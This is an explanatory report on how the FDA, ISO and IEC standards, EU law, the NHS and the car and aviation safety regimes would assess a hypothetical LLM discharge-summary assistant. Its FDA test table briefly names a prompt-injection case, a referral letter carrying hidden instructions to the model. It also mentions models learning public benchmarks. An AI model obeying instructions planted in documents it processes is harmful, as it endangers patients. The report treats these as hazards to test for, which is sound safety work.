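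In its discussion paper of 18 August 2026, the FDA asks 26 questions. The agency states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no change of policy and does not set out what evidence the agency will expect in future submissions. The FDA also leaves open whether it has the legal authority to do everything in the paper. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) estimates that formal policy could be months or years away.

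The paper follows two meetings of the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee. In November 2024, according to the FDA's summary, the committee recommended that manufacturers report how repeatable a device's output is, how often it hallucinates or makes other errors, how severe those errors are, and how it performs in stress tests. The committee acknowledged that manufacturers might struggle to supply all this information for a model built by another company.

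The November 2025 meeting was about mental health devices, which may help explain why the discussion paper covers long conversations and decisions to send someone for urgent care. Both matter more for a therapy chatbot than for a tool that drafts documents.

### The risk grid

The FDA proposes to place each function of a device on a grid. One axis measures how independently the function acts, from giving non-directive information, to giving information that directs action, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting fully autonomously. The other measures the consequences of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

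Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports the agency's examples of how it ranks risk. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department ranks high, even though the advice is only information. Among autonomous actions, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make advice less directive, and sending everyone to hospital also counts as a harm.

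The discharge assistant has functions in several parts of the grid.

| Function | Independence | Consequences of an error |
|---|---|---|
| States the follow-up date | Action-directing | Limited |
| Lists current drugs and allergies | Between non-directive and action-directing | Severe |
| Proposes a medication change | Action-directing | Severe |
| Sends the signed list to the pharmacy | Supervised action, or autonomous if nobody confirms the sending | Severe |

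In *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), Lenz, a regulatory consultant at a law firm, compares the grid with ISO 14971. Lenz treats independence as the probability of harm, since more independence means less oversight, and the other axis as severity. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because independence affects only whether somebody catches an error. An assistant that omits an allergy from 1 summary in 50 would occupy the same place on the grid as one that omits it from 1 in 500. The label "supervised" can also make a product look safer than it is if supervisors sign without reading. The grid can help a manufacturer decide how much evidence to gather, but it can't replace a risk estimate.

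Covington's lawyers point out that the FDA also does not say which functions are devices, how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to classes I, II and III.

### Ten elements to test

Before release, the FDA would evaluate a device roughly as medical schools and licensing boards evaluate doctors. Nobody tests a medical student on every possible patient either, the agency reasons, according to Digital Health Insights. The first stage is benchmarking, or running many tests away from patients. The table pairs the ten proposed elements with tests from the assistant's hazard analysis.

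| Element | What testers would look for | A test for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising danger and escalating | False reassurance, too little or too much alarm | The summary must keep the word "suspicious" before "nodule" |
| Staying within scope | Obeying hidden instructions, needless refusals | A referral letter contains instructions to the model |
| Calibration and deferral | False confidence | Two notes disagree about warfarin, and the draft must point this out |
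| Clinical knowledge and task fidelity | Missed interactions and contraindications | A pregnant patient is taking methotrexate |
| Gathering and analysing information | Missing facts, premature conclusions | A penicillin allergy appears only in free text |
| Quantities and measurements | Wrong doses and unit conversions | Methotrexate once a week must not become once a day |
| Communication | Unclear language, automation bias (trusting a machine too readily) | Doctors review drafts with planted errors |
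| Robustness and reproducibility | Answers that change with repetition, wording or order | The same record ten times, with the notes in different orders |
| Performance across subgroups | Worse results for some patients | The same illness at different ages and in translated notes |
| Agentic competencies | Unnoticed tool errors, irreversible steps without a human checkpoint | A consultant stops a drug after a junior doctor has signed |

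Without the last column, a manufacturer could satisfy "clinical knowledge" with exam questions and never give the assistant a record with a stopped drug.

The FDA would test the finished device as hospitals will use it, not the foundation model alone, so the results would also reflect the device's retrieval and filters. Even this test may not reproduce the failure involving the consultant's stop order, which also depends on the hospital's order system and the pharmacy. The manufacturer sells neither, so it would have to build a simulated hospital around the device to reproduce that failure.

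The agency is also considering whether independent organisations could run benchmarks and maintain the test data. Shared benchmarks would let reviewers compare products and make it harder for manufacturers to choose easy questions. But models can learn public benchmarks. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025) cites research in which subtle changes to a well-known programming benchmark lowered the performance of 51 models by an average of 39.4 per cent. Shared benchmarks would also miss hazards specific to one product, so manufacturers would still need their own test scenarios.

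### Five ways to confirm the results

The second stage is clinical confirmation. The FDA describes five approaches, in order of increasing rigour and exposure of patients:

- *Retrospective evaluation* runs the device on past patients' records.
- *Shadow deployment* runs it on current patients but keeps the output out of their care.
- *Standardised patient interactions* use trained actors. These suit a chatbot better than the assistant, for which doctors could instead review drafts about invented patients.
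- *Clinician adjudication* has clinicians judge the device's output on real cases.
- *Prospective studies* follow new patients while people use the device, sometimes in a randomised trial.

The agency would not demand a prospective study for every device. But the first two approaches can measure how often the assistant omits an allergy, not how often doctors then miss the omission, because nobody is relying on the draft. These two rates are the first two factors in the allergy chain, and a submission based on shadow deployment would supply only the first.

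When a device produces text that has no single correct version, the FDA suggests comparing the text with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with what a median clinician would write in practice. The second comparison could be lenient because physicians' records often have omissions. The manufacturer would therefore need a separate limit for severe errors.

### Who grades the answers

According to the FDA's minutes of the 2024 meeting, FDA scientist Aldo Badano said that grading by benchmark risks overfitting (doing well on the test data but not elsewhere), grading by experts is expensive and subjective, and grading by another model needs careful oversight.

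The discussion paper would require graders to be independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer. Innolitics quotes the agency as saying this expectation "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM". The consultancy, which has promoted LLM graders since 2024, takes this to mean that LLM graders are acceptable if independent and qualified. The quotation supports the independence condition but does not set a required level of accuracy.

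Innolitics proposed that people audit the grader, with acceptance rates above 95 per cent as the target. If that means agreement with human graders, a grader that passes every summary could meet the target when serious errors are rare. The share of planted errors that the grader catches would be a better measure.

### Master files and agents

For devices that rely on another company's model, the FDA suggests a voluntary *master file*. The model's developer would give the agency confidential information, such as the model's architecture, the sources of its training data, its known failures in healthcare and its benchmark results for different groups of patients. The developer would also commit to announcing updates. A device maker could then refer to the file with the developer's permission.

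This would help the FDA's reviewers more than the device maker's safety team. The team needs to know about the model's failures when it fills in the FMEA worksheet, but being allowed to refer to a confidential file would not let the team read it. Developers may also decline to take part, and the agency asks what would make the scheme useful when they have "limited incentive to disclose". A device maker should therefore seek the same information through its contract with the supplier.

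The FDA proposes no separate rules for agents. It notes that some agents may not be devices, and asks whether multi-step action, use of outside tools and fewer chances for human review call for extra evaluation. The STPA of the pharmacy list suggests that they do, because tests of the text would not reveal that a doctor's signature was out of date.

### Where the hazard analysis fits

Each of the four documents below fits naturally into an FDA submission, though the FDA does not require manufacturers to use any of them by name.

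| Document | In a submission today | In the discussion paper's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard list | Risk assessment | Position on the grid and choice of elements to test |
| FMEA | Risk assessment, with a control and a test for each failure | Severity of each failure and pass marks for benchmarks |
| STPA | Safety requirements and software design | Tests of agents and human checkpoints |
| Scenario set | Test protocols and results | Benchmark cases and errors to look for during clinical confirmation |

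Lenz observes that benchmarking and confirmation are essentially what device makers already call verification and validation. She also identifies the most important omission, which is that the FDA does not discuss how to write design inputs for a device whose output varies. Manufacturers should derive their acceptance criteria from design inputs, and Lenz argues that the question of how to write these inputs should come before the choice of tests.

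A hazard analysis can supply such a criterion. The assistant's manufacturer had set a limit of one severe allergic reaction in five years, or 2 per million summaries. If *a* is the share of drafts that omit an allergy and the other three factors keep their assumed values, then

a × 0.30 × 0.02 × 0.10 ≤ 0.000002

a ≤ 1/300.

The design input would be "no more than 1 draft in 300 omits a recorded allergy". By the 3/n rule, the manufacturer would need about 900 tests without such an omission. If family doctors prescribe a conflicting drug in 40 per cent of the cases where the draft omits an allergy, instead of 2 per cent, the limit becomes 1 in 6,000 and the manufacturer needs about 18,000 tests without an omission.

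If the software check on the allergy field catches 95 per cent of omissions, the model's own limit in the worse case goes back to 1 in 300. This does not apply on wards that record allergies in free text. So the right pass mark depends on the controls around the model and on how hospitals and family doctors work, which a shared exam cannot reflect.

### The comments

More than 500 comments had arrived by the time RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, published its article *GenAI*. They came from patients, providers and device companies, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026).

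Provider groups want the FDA to hold developers responsible for how well their devices work, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). In 2024, according to RAPS, the advisory committee was divided, with some members placing this responsibility with manufacturers and others with the health systems that use the devices. The American Medical Association has separately called for oversight proportionate to risk.

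The U.S. Chamber of Commerce represents businesses that include device makers, model developers and health systems. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports using the grid to identify hazards, choose controls and decide how much evidence to collect, but not to determine a device's legal class or route to market. The Chamber wants objective criteria and worked examples because two companies could place similar products differently. It also warns that sharp boundaries would tempt manufacturers to design around them. It prefers tests of specific tasks to a general finding of "competency". The assistant's hazard analysis supports that preference, because general medical skill does not guarantee that a model will detect a stop order.

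The FDA is considering whether functions that patients use directly carry more risk, because patients may be less able to recognise a wrong answer. The Chamber objects that a tool that gives a patient something to discuss at her next appointment is less dangerous than one that tells her to change a dose now. It wants the consequences axis to reflect whether a qualified person reviews the output first.

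Both proposals count a doctor's chance to intervene on the severity axis. In ISO 14971's terms, that chance affects probability, because an overdose is equally severe whether or not a doctor could have stopped it. The grid's other axis already accounts for supervision, so the Chamber's version could count the same reviewer twice, as assessors sometimes do when they score an FMEA.

Doctors and manufacturers also have opposite interests in how much credit a manufacturer gets for a doctor's review. With more credit, the manufacturer needs less evidence about its own software, and the doctor takes more of the blame when an error gets through. A fair rule would credit the manufacturer only for the share of planted errors that doctors catch.

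The FDA may also lack some of the powers that the commenters are arguing about. In January 2025, the device industry's lobby group AdvaMed considered the agency's existing tools sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted it to update its routes to market (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*). Lenz thinks the proposals for design and premarket testing fit existing processes, but that some of those for monitoring devices after release may need new authority.

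## What international standards, the European Union and the United Kingdom ask for

Regulators in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom all recognise ISO 14971, so a manufacturer that sells the discharge assistant in several countries can base its submissions on one risk management process. The laws in these jurisdictions differ in how far a manufacturer must reduce a risk, which harms count and who checks the file.

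### What ISO 14971 fixes and what it leaves open

According to the final draft of ISO's machine learning guidance, ISO 14971 requires a company's top managers to provide adequate resources, assign competent people, write a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable, and review whether the risk management process still works. Competence covers the device's use as well as its technology, so a team of software engineers working on the assistant would also need someone who knows how wards discharge patients.

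The risk management plan must also include criteria for accepting risks whose probability nobody can estimate. Before release, the manufacturer checks whether the team carried out the plan, whether the overall residual risk is acceptable, and whether there is a way to collect information from real use.

Neither the standard nor its companion guide, ISO/TR 24971, requires a particular method of analysis, though the guide describes several, including FMEA, fault trees and HAZOP. An auditor therefore cannot reject the assistant's file just because it lacks an STPA. The auditor can still ask how the team looked for problems of timing and authority, and a team that did only an FMEA would struggle to answer.

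The manufacturer sets its own limit for acceptable risk, but its policy has to take account of regulations, the state of the art and the concerns of the people affected. It therefore needs a reason for its limit of one severe allergic reaction in five years. It could justify the limit by comparison with summaries that doctors write unaided, but nobody has counted the reactions that follow those summaries.

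European law narrows this freedom. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk, so a risk within the company's own limit may still need reducing. In the severity-first table for the assistant, a wrong follow-up date in 3.6 per cent of summaries needed only a justification. A European reviewer could argue that copying the date from the booking system would prevent most of these errors without any disadvantage to patients.

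### When nobody can estimate the probability of failure

IEC 62304, the international standard for developing medical device software, sorts software into three safety classes. Software belongs in class C if its failure could contribute to death or serious injury, in class B if the worst outcome is a lesser injury, and in class A if it cannot lead to an unacceptable risk. Higher classes require more design records and more testing. To assign the class, the manufacturer must assume that the probability of software failure is 1, but may then take into account controls outside the software.

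The reason is that software does not fail at random, as a worn part does. Leveson and Thomas gave the same reason for leaving probabilities out of STPA. How often a bug causes a failure depends on how often the conditions that trigger it occur, which the programmers seldom know. Where a probability cannot be estimated, ISO 14971 similarly has the manufacturer list the possible consequences and judge the risk from those.

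The assumption applies to the software's failure, not to the harm. In the allergy chain, suppose that 15 per cent of patients have an allergy on record and the model omits every one. With the other factors unchanged, the probability of a severe reaction is

0.15 × 0.30 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.00009,

or nine a year for a hospital group that produces 100,000 summaries. The earlier estimate was 0.12 a year and the manufacturer's limit is 0.2. Controls outside the model would have to stop about 98 per cent of the omissions to meet that limit, and the check against the allergy field was assumed to stop only 95 per cent. Nine is too high as a forecast, since doctors would soon notice that no summary ever mentioned an allergy. As a design exercise it is useful, because it shows how much of the safety case rests on the model behaving well.

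The reasoning behind the convention only partly fits an LLM, because testers can measure the model's error rate and a manufacturer could argue that it therefore need not assume the worst. But that rate may not hold on wards that record allergies as free text, and a new model version can change it. The manufacturer would do better to assume the worst case when deciding which controls to build, and to use the measured rate when checking whether the finished product meets its limit. The assistant belongs in class C unless external controls are strong enough to lower its class.

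IEC 62304 also has rules for software that somebody else wrote for other purposes, which it calls "software of unknown provenance". The manufacturer has to record the exact version, specify what it needs the component to do, and review the supplier's published list of known faults. A foundation model fits the definition well, but its supplier may not publish the kind of bug list that a database supplier would. If the supplier publishes only benchmark scores and general warnings, the team has to find specific faults itself, such as a tendency to drop "suspicious" before "nodule".

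### Machine learning guidance that leaves out language models

In June 2026, ISO published ISO/TS 24971-2, which explains how to apply ISO 14971 to medical devices that use machine learning (ISO, 2026). It adds no requirements. It also excludes devices that use LLMs or generative AI, so the most relevant guidance does not officially apply to the assistant.

According to a review by the testing and certification organisation NSF, *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), the document has four parts that a risk team would use directly. A 15-row table traces hazards through sequences of events to harms and possible controls, covering problems such as poor data, overfitting, bias and overtrust. A catalogue of questions helps a team identify hazards, though its writers warn against using it as a checklist. A scale of autonomy runs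 from level 0, manual support, to level 5, full autonomy with continuous learning. The guidance on the period after release distinguishes between improving a product's concept, retraining its model and letting it learn continuously, because each brings different risks.

The document can exclude LLMs even though they meet its own definition of a machine learning model, so NSF goes too far in calling the exclusion self-contradictory. NSF's stronger objection is that it is unclear whether the exclusion covers some products that use a foundation model only to sort inputs into a few classes.

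Suppose the assistant's maker adds an LLM component that reads free-text notes and returns only "allergy", "no allergy" or "unclear". Doctors can label the right answers in advance and the team can count the errors, as with any other classifier. The guidance would suit this component well, but a strict reading of the scope excludes it. NSF advises manufacturers to decide for themselves where the scope ends and to justify that decision in their risk files.

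The scope statement doesn't explain the exclusion, but the rest of the document suggests some reasons. NSF observes that the document assumes models with a limited range of outputs, a definable right answer and inputs that vary little. Discharge summaries fit none of these assumptions. The document also defines test data as separate from training data, and the assistant's maker cannot confirm that separation for a foundation model whose training data it has never seen. The document's age is probably another reason, since it builds on American guidance from 2023, when few manufacturers were putting LLMs into devices.

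The assistant's team can still borrow from it, provided the file does not claim that the document covers the product.

| Part of the document | What the team can borrow | What it has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard table | Entries on poor data, bias and overtrust | Omissions, inventions, changed words and hidden instructions |
| Question catalogue | Prompts for the first workshop | Questions about retrieval, fixed instructions and tools |
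| Autonomy scale | Separate levels for drafting a list and sending it | Rules on which tools the model may call |
| Guidance for after release | Version records, and criteria for going back to an old version | Changes that the model's supplier makes |

In the draft, ISO also advises manufacturers, whatever the model, to set performance criteria when they develop the concept, before test results can influence them. It keeps these criteria separate from those for acceptable risk. For example, "no more than 1 draft in 300 omits an allergy" is a performance criterion, while "at most one severe reaction in five years" is a risk criterion.

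NSF also points out that the document mentions problems such as sample size and the reliability of human labels but gives no method for handling them. A file could therefore cite the document at every clause and still lack the statistics a careful reviewer would want.

### Two European laws for one device

Under the MDR, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It moves to class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Because the assistant proposes drug changes, it would fall into one of these classes, probably a high one. A tool that only condensed notes would be harder to classify, because software that just stores or transmits records is not a medical device.

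A notified body must assess devices in Class IIa and above. This requirement also makes an AI device high-risk under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that the high-risk category includes any AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the MDR requires a third party to assess that device. In 2026 lawmakers narrowed the definition of "safety component" to leave out features that only add convenience or assist users. The change would not affect the assistant's classification, because the assistant is itself the device.

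Article 9 of the AI Act requires a risk management system that runs throughout the product's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, estimate them for intended use and foreseeable misuse, add what it learns after release, and adopt suitable controls. Much of this will look familiar, and the Act even defines risk as ISO 14971 does. It differs from the device rules on a few points:

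- The risks include those to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. A leaked medication list that injured nobody fell outside ISO 14971's definition of harm in the STPA, but it belongs in an Article 9 analysis.
- The provider must test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it has defined beforehand. The limit of 1 omission in 300 drafts is such a threshold.
- The provider must consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. Restricting the assistant to adult wards deals with the first group, if children's wards do not start using it anyway.

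Article 9 also allows a manufacturer to combine these steps with the risk management it already does under other EU laws, so the assistant needs only one hazard list, with some extra rows.

The notified body first audits the manufacturer's quality system, then examines the technical documentation, which includes the risk management file, the test results and the clinical evaluation. It examines this documentation for every class III device and for a sample of devices in the lower classes. It returns at least once a year, and sometimes without warning. The AI Act also lets it demand more tests, run its own and, if all other checks prove insufficient, request access to the trained model. The assistant's maker cannot grant access to a model it only rents, so it should discuss this with its supplier before signing a contract.

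### The new dates

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date to 2 August 2028 because standards and national authorities were not ready. The law firm Cooley gives the original date as 2 August 2027, so the delay is one year.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendment takes effect, and notified bodies for devices may assess high-risk AI, under certain conditions, for 18 months |
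| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission's guidelines on combining the AI Act with product laws |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which duties it will limit because a product law already gives equal protection |
| 27 January 2028 | The 18 months end |
| 2 August 2028 | The duties for high-risk AI apply to medical devices |

The temporary permission for notified bodies ends six months before the duties start. A body without full designation under the AI Act by then could not assess the assistant under the new rules. Designations will also specify types of AI technology, so the manufacturer should ask its notified body now whether it is applying, and for which types.

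A manufacturer that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a product type and model before the date can go on selling that type and model without meeting the new duties. A significant change to the design ends this exemption (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), and replacing the foundation model would probably count as one. The rule therefore gives manufacturers a reason to keep an old foundation model even when a newer one makes fewer errors, although the supplier may withdraw the old version and force the change.

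### The dispute over double regulation

The trade association MedTech Europe (2026) wanted the AI requirements written into the device regulations so that manufacturers would face one set of rules. It argues in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* that this would not weaken the requirements for human oversight, transparency, robustness, data governance and logging, which notified bodies that specialise in devices would check. By its account, the European Parliament supported full integration, but the Council, which represents the member states, insisted on keeping both laws in parallel. Machinery makers did get the single set of rules that device makers had asked for.

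The amendment's own preamble defends having two laws on the grounds that the AI Act addresses risks specific to AI, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness and attacks by outsiders, and so complements the product laws without duplicating them. The example of the assistant partly supports this. If the assistant wrote worse summaries for patients whose notes had been translated, a team that looked only for injuries might record a few minor errors and miss the unequal treatment. The claim that device rules already cover AI is also weakest for products like this one, because the new ISO guidance excludes them.

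Industry's complaint about duplicated paperwork is still fair. A manufacturer with two separate files could rate the warfarin error differently in each, or correct one and not the other. But this supports having a single file and a single assessment more strongly than it supports dropping any of the requirements, and the AI Act already allows a manufacturer to integrate most of the work.

The question is open again because the EU is revising the device regulations. *Medical devices*, a European Parliament research note (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026), describes the Commission's proposal of 16 December 2025, which followed an evaluation that found unnecessary costs, bottlenecks and delays in patients' access to devices. The proposal would make the device rules the main framework for medical AI and apply the AI Act only to a limited extent. *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*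 (Trevino) reports that the proposal would also relax the classification of certain devices and abolish the fixed five-year cycle for renewing certificates.

The Parliament's public health committee adopted its position in early December 2026. It largely kept the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The Council adopted its position on 8 December. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final law, so a manufacturer should plan for both sets of rules to apply in August 2028.

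TÜV-Verband, which represents German inspection companies, warned that the committee's exemptions from the AI Act and its cuts to independent checks could create new risks for patients. In *Medizinprodukte*, it criticised the Council's position on similar grounds and proposed lighter, cheaper checks for manufacturers with a proven record of quality instead. Some of its members earn money from these assessments, while MedTech Europe's members pay for them. Its warning matters most for a product like the assistant if a lower class would remove the notified body, because nobody outside the company would then read the hazard analysis before release.

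Manufacturers also lack a harmonised standard for Article 9. A product that follows such a standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, which makes the notified body's decision much more predictable. The European standards organisations have been drafting one on AI risk management, prEN 18228. Lawmakers cited delays to the AI Act's standards when they postponed the duties. ISO 14971 is not a full substitute because it does not cover fundamental rights. Until the new standard is final, the assistant's team can extend its ISO 14971 file and record which rows address which paragraph of Article 9.

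### The United Kingdom

In England, two NHS standards apply to health software whether or not it is a medical device. DCB0129 covers the manufacturer, and DCB0160 covers the organisation that puts the software into use. Both must keep a *hazard log*, which records every hazard with its causes, controls and remaining risk. They must also write a *clinical safety case report*, in which they use that evidence to argue that the software is safe enough to use. Each must name a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management, who approves the work.

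US medical device law would probably not cover a discharge tool that only summarised notes, but the NHS would still require a hazard log and a safety case from both the tool's maker and the hospital.

DCB0160 fills a gap that ISO 14971 leaves. Several of the assistant's most important risk factors depend on the hospital, including how many wards record allergies in free text, how much time doctors have to read a draft and whether the IT department has loosened the dose filter. The manufacturer can only assume what these are, but DCB0160 requires somebody at the hospital to examine them and sign the result. This works only if the manufacturer states its assumptions. If its safety case relies on doctors missing no more than 30 per cent of omitted allergies, the hospital's safety officer needs to see that number and find out whether it is realistic on a short-staffed ward.

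In guidance published in April 2025, NHS England applied these standards to AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. It expects suppliers to meet DCB0129 and hospitals to meet DCB0160. It also regards summarising with generative AI as more than transcription, so a product that does this is likely to be a medical device and needs at least class I registration with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK regulator. For most class I software, the manufacturer declares compliance itself. The same scribe could therefore need a notified body's assessment in France but go on sale in England without one, and the hospital's safety officer might be the first person outside the manufacturer to read its hazard log.

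The MHRA has also run trials, called the AI Airlock, in which companies and regulators work out what evidence is needed for a new kind of product. The first group, announced in December 2024, included a Philips tool that drafts the conclusion of a radiology report and Automedica's SmartGuideline, which uses a language model to answer clinicians' questions from national guidelines. The pilot focused on detecting errors in AI output, explaining that output to clinicians and monitoring products after release. The Philips tool is similar to the discharge-summary assistant, since both shorten a record and can leave out an important word. Taking part in the trial is not approval, and a trial with a handful of products cannot establish a failure rate for discharge summaries.

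According to RAPS's *Euro Roundup*, the MHRA planned to adopt new pre-market regulations for Great Britain in December 2026 and bring them into force in June 2027. They would require fuller technical documentation and stronger evidence from manufacturers who claim that their device is equivalent to an existing one. A manufacturer that claimed its assistant was equivalent to an earlier scribe would then have to show that the two behave alike, which is difficult if they run on different foundation models.

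## How cars, aircraft and nuclear plants handle the same evidence

Under ISO 14971, each manufacturer sets its own limit of acceptable risk. Aviation and nuclear regulators publish numerical targets, and they have been slow to allow learned components, which are software whose behaviour comes from training data rather than hand-written rules. The car industry falls somewhere between these two approaches.

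### Cars

In the European Union, a national authority must approve each type of car before anyone can sell it. American manufacturers certify their own cars, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can order a recall if a car is unsafe. ISO 26262, the international standard on electrical and electronic faults in cars, is voluntary in both places, though carmakers usually require their suppliers to follow it. But UN rules on steering and braking, which the EU applies, require the manufacturer to show the authority how complex electronics behave when they fail.

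In an ISO 26262 hazard analysis, the team assumes that a fault has happened in a particular driving situation and gives three scores:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- Exposure runs from E0 (practically never) to E4 (the situation takes up more than 10 per cent of driving time).
- Controllability runs from C0 (easily controlled) to C3 (fewer than 90 per cent of drivers could avoid the harm).

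A lookup table converts the three scores into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), and adding the scores gives the same result. A total of 10 means level D, the strictest, while 9, 8 and 7 mean C, B and A. If the total is below 7 or any score is 0, ordinary quality management is enough.

On this scale an omitted allergy would get S3 because it can kill, E4 because 15 per cent of patients have an antibiotic allergy on record, and C3 because the doctor was assumed to catch only 70 per cent of omissions. Together these scores give level D, which carmakers commonly assign to steering. But if the team defines the situation as "an allergic patient who is later prescribed the drug", and 2 per cent of allergic patients are prescribed it, as assumed, the situation covers only 0.3 per cent of all patients. Exposure then drops to E2 and the level to B, though the product is no safer. An auditor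 should therefore check how the team defined each situation before looking at the scores.

The level determines how much design and testing work ISO 26262 requires. The standard also requires that random hardware faults defeat a safety function less than once in 100 million hours at level D, and less than once in 10 million hours at levels B and C. It sets no failure rate for software, so a language model would have no numerical limit to meet.

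The standard's most useful idea for the assistant is *decomposition*. If two sufficiently independent elements can each prevent the hazard, the manufacturer may divide the requirement between them. It can, for example, assign all of level D to a simple monitor and none to the complicated component beside it. The software that blocks a signature until the draft matches the allergy field could serve as the monitor. On free-text wards, where that check does not work, the model would have to meet the whole requirement alone, and nobody has shown that it can.

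ISO 26262 deals with faults, and ISO 21448 with designs that are inadequate even when nothing has broken. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, first published in December 2024, covers safety-related systems that use AI in mass-produced road vehicles. It describes properties of AI systems that a manufacturer can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. It focuses on machine learning but omits the details of particular methods, such as deep neural networks, and gives no specific guidance on software tools that use AI. An engineer who has a language model draft a hazard list would therefore have to look elsewhere for rules on checking the list.

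UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) is a voluntary American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. The manufacturer writes a safety case that must cover every topic on the standard's long lists or give a reason for leaving it out, and an independent assessor then checks the case. The standard sets no maximum crash rate or minimum test mileage. It also prescribes no technology, so its method would suit a language model better than ISO 26262 does, although someone would have to replace the topics about pedestrians with topics about drug lists.

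### Scenario catalogues and audits

European authorities use both tests and an audit to approve fully automated vehicles. Under a 2022 EU regulation, the manufacturer has to cover a minimum set of traffic scenarios, such as another car cutting in, and derive more from the conditions in which the vehicle will operate. The authority audits the company's safety management, examines its hazard analysis, and runs its own tests on tracks and public roads. After approval, the manufacturer has to report safety-related incidents.

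The regulation gives an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the 3/n rule, showing directly that vehicles meet this limit would take 30 million hours without a death, or almost three and a half years for 1,000 vehicles driving day and night. The authority has to decide long before then, so it has to rely on the audit for much of the confidence that tests cannot provide.

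The audit half of this transfers easily because notified bodies already audit device makers, but the catalogue is harder to transfer. Traffic scenarios have measurable dimensions, such as speed and distance, and a car that brakes in time for gaps of 20 and 30 metres will probably manage 25. No such scale connects two ward notes, and Gourabathina and colleagues found that a change of tone alone can lower a model's accuracy. A shared catalogue of discharge records would be worth having as a minimum test, but passing it would be weaker evidence about untested records than passing a traffic catalogue is about untested scenarios.

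### Aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certify each type of aircraft. The applicant must assess what happens when each function is lost or goes wrong, and the usual way to start is a *functional hazard assessment*. It sorts the resulting failure conditions into classes, which for large aeroplanes have these targets:

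| Class | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, perhaps some injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people on board | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A |

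In addition, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable it is.

Regulators derived the figure of one in a billion from past accident rates. Historically, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of these accidents, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and allowed each one a hundredth of that rate, or one per billion flight hours.

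The assistant's manufacturer could do the same calculation. It set a limit of one severe allergic reaction in five years, or 2 per million summaries, without considering how much risk other chains of events add. Suppose it decided to tolerate one severe injury a year from all causes in a hospital group that produces 100,000 summaries a year, or 10 per million, and its analysis found 50 chains that could lead to such an injury. Dividing the total equally would limit each chain to 0.2 per million, a tenth of the present allergy limit.

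The probability targets do not apply directly to software. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, the class of the failure condition determines how much evidence the developer must produce. For the more severe classes, the developer must trace requirements through the design to the code and back, so that a reviewer can find out why any given line exists.

Learned components break that chain. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) examined whether existing aerospace standards are compatible with machine learning and outlined what a new one would need. SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, have been drafting a joint standard since then, and their presentation of it, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), explains that people cannot directly understand the design of a complex trained model or trace its details to what the system is supposed to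 do. For example, a programmer can point to the rule in the assistant's dose filter that rejects daily methotrexate, but nobody can identify the numbers inside the language model that stop it from changing a weekly dose to a daily one.

The draft standard deals with this by narrowing its scope. Engineers draw a boundary around the model and its data processing, treat everything inside as one unit, and set requirements for its performance and data. The first version covers only supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples with known answers, and the model must stop learning before anyone uses it. Developers must still complete the functional hazard assessment, and they cannot use the standard if that assessment requires software above level C.

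A discharge assistant would fall outside these limits. Developers train language models mainly to predict text and then often use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. SAE International and EUROCAE leave reinforcement learning to a second issue. An omitted allergy that kills one patient would also correspond most closely to the hazardous class, and so to level B. SAE International and EUROCAE also state that a deployed model is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, which is a poor fit for a component whose output varies from run to run.

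The standard is also late. An earlier version of EUROCAE's working group page gave a target of 31 December 2025, and the August 2025 presentation gave June 2026. The first SAE ballot had drawn about 1,800 comments. In December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Companion reports on reinforcement learning and worked examples should follow in mid-2027.

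### Europe's aviation rules for AI

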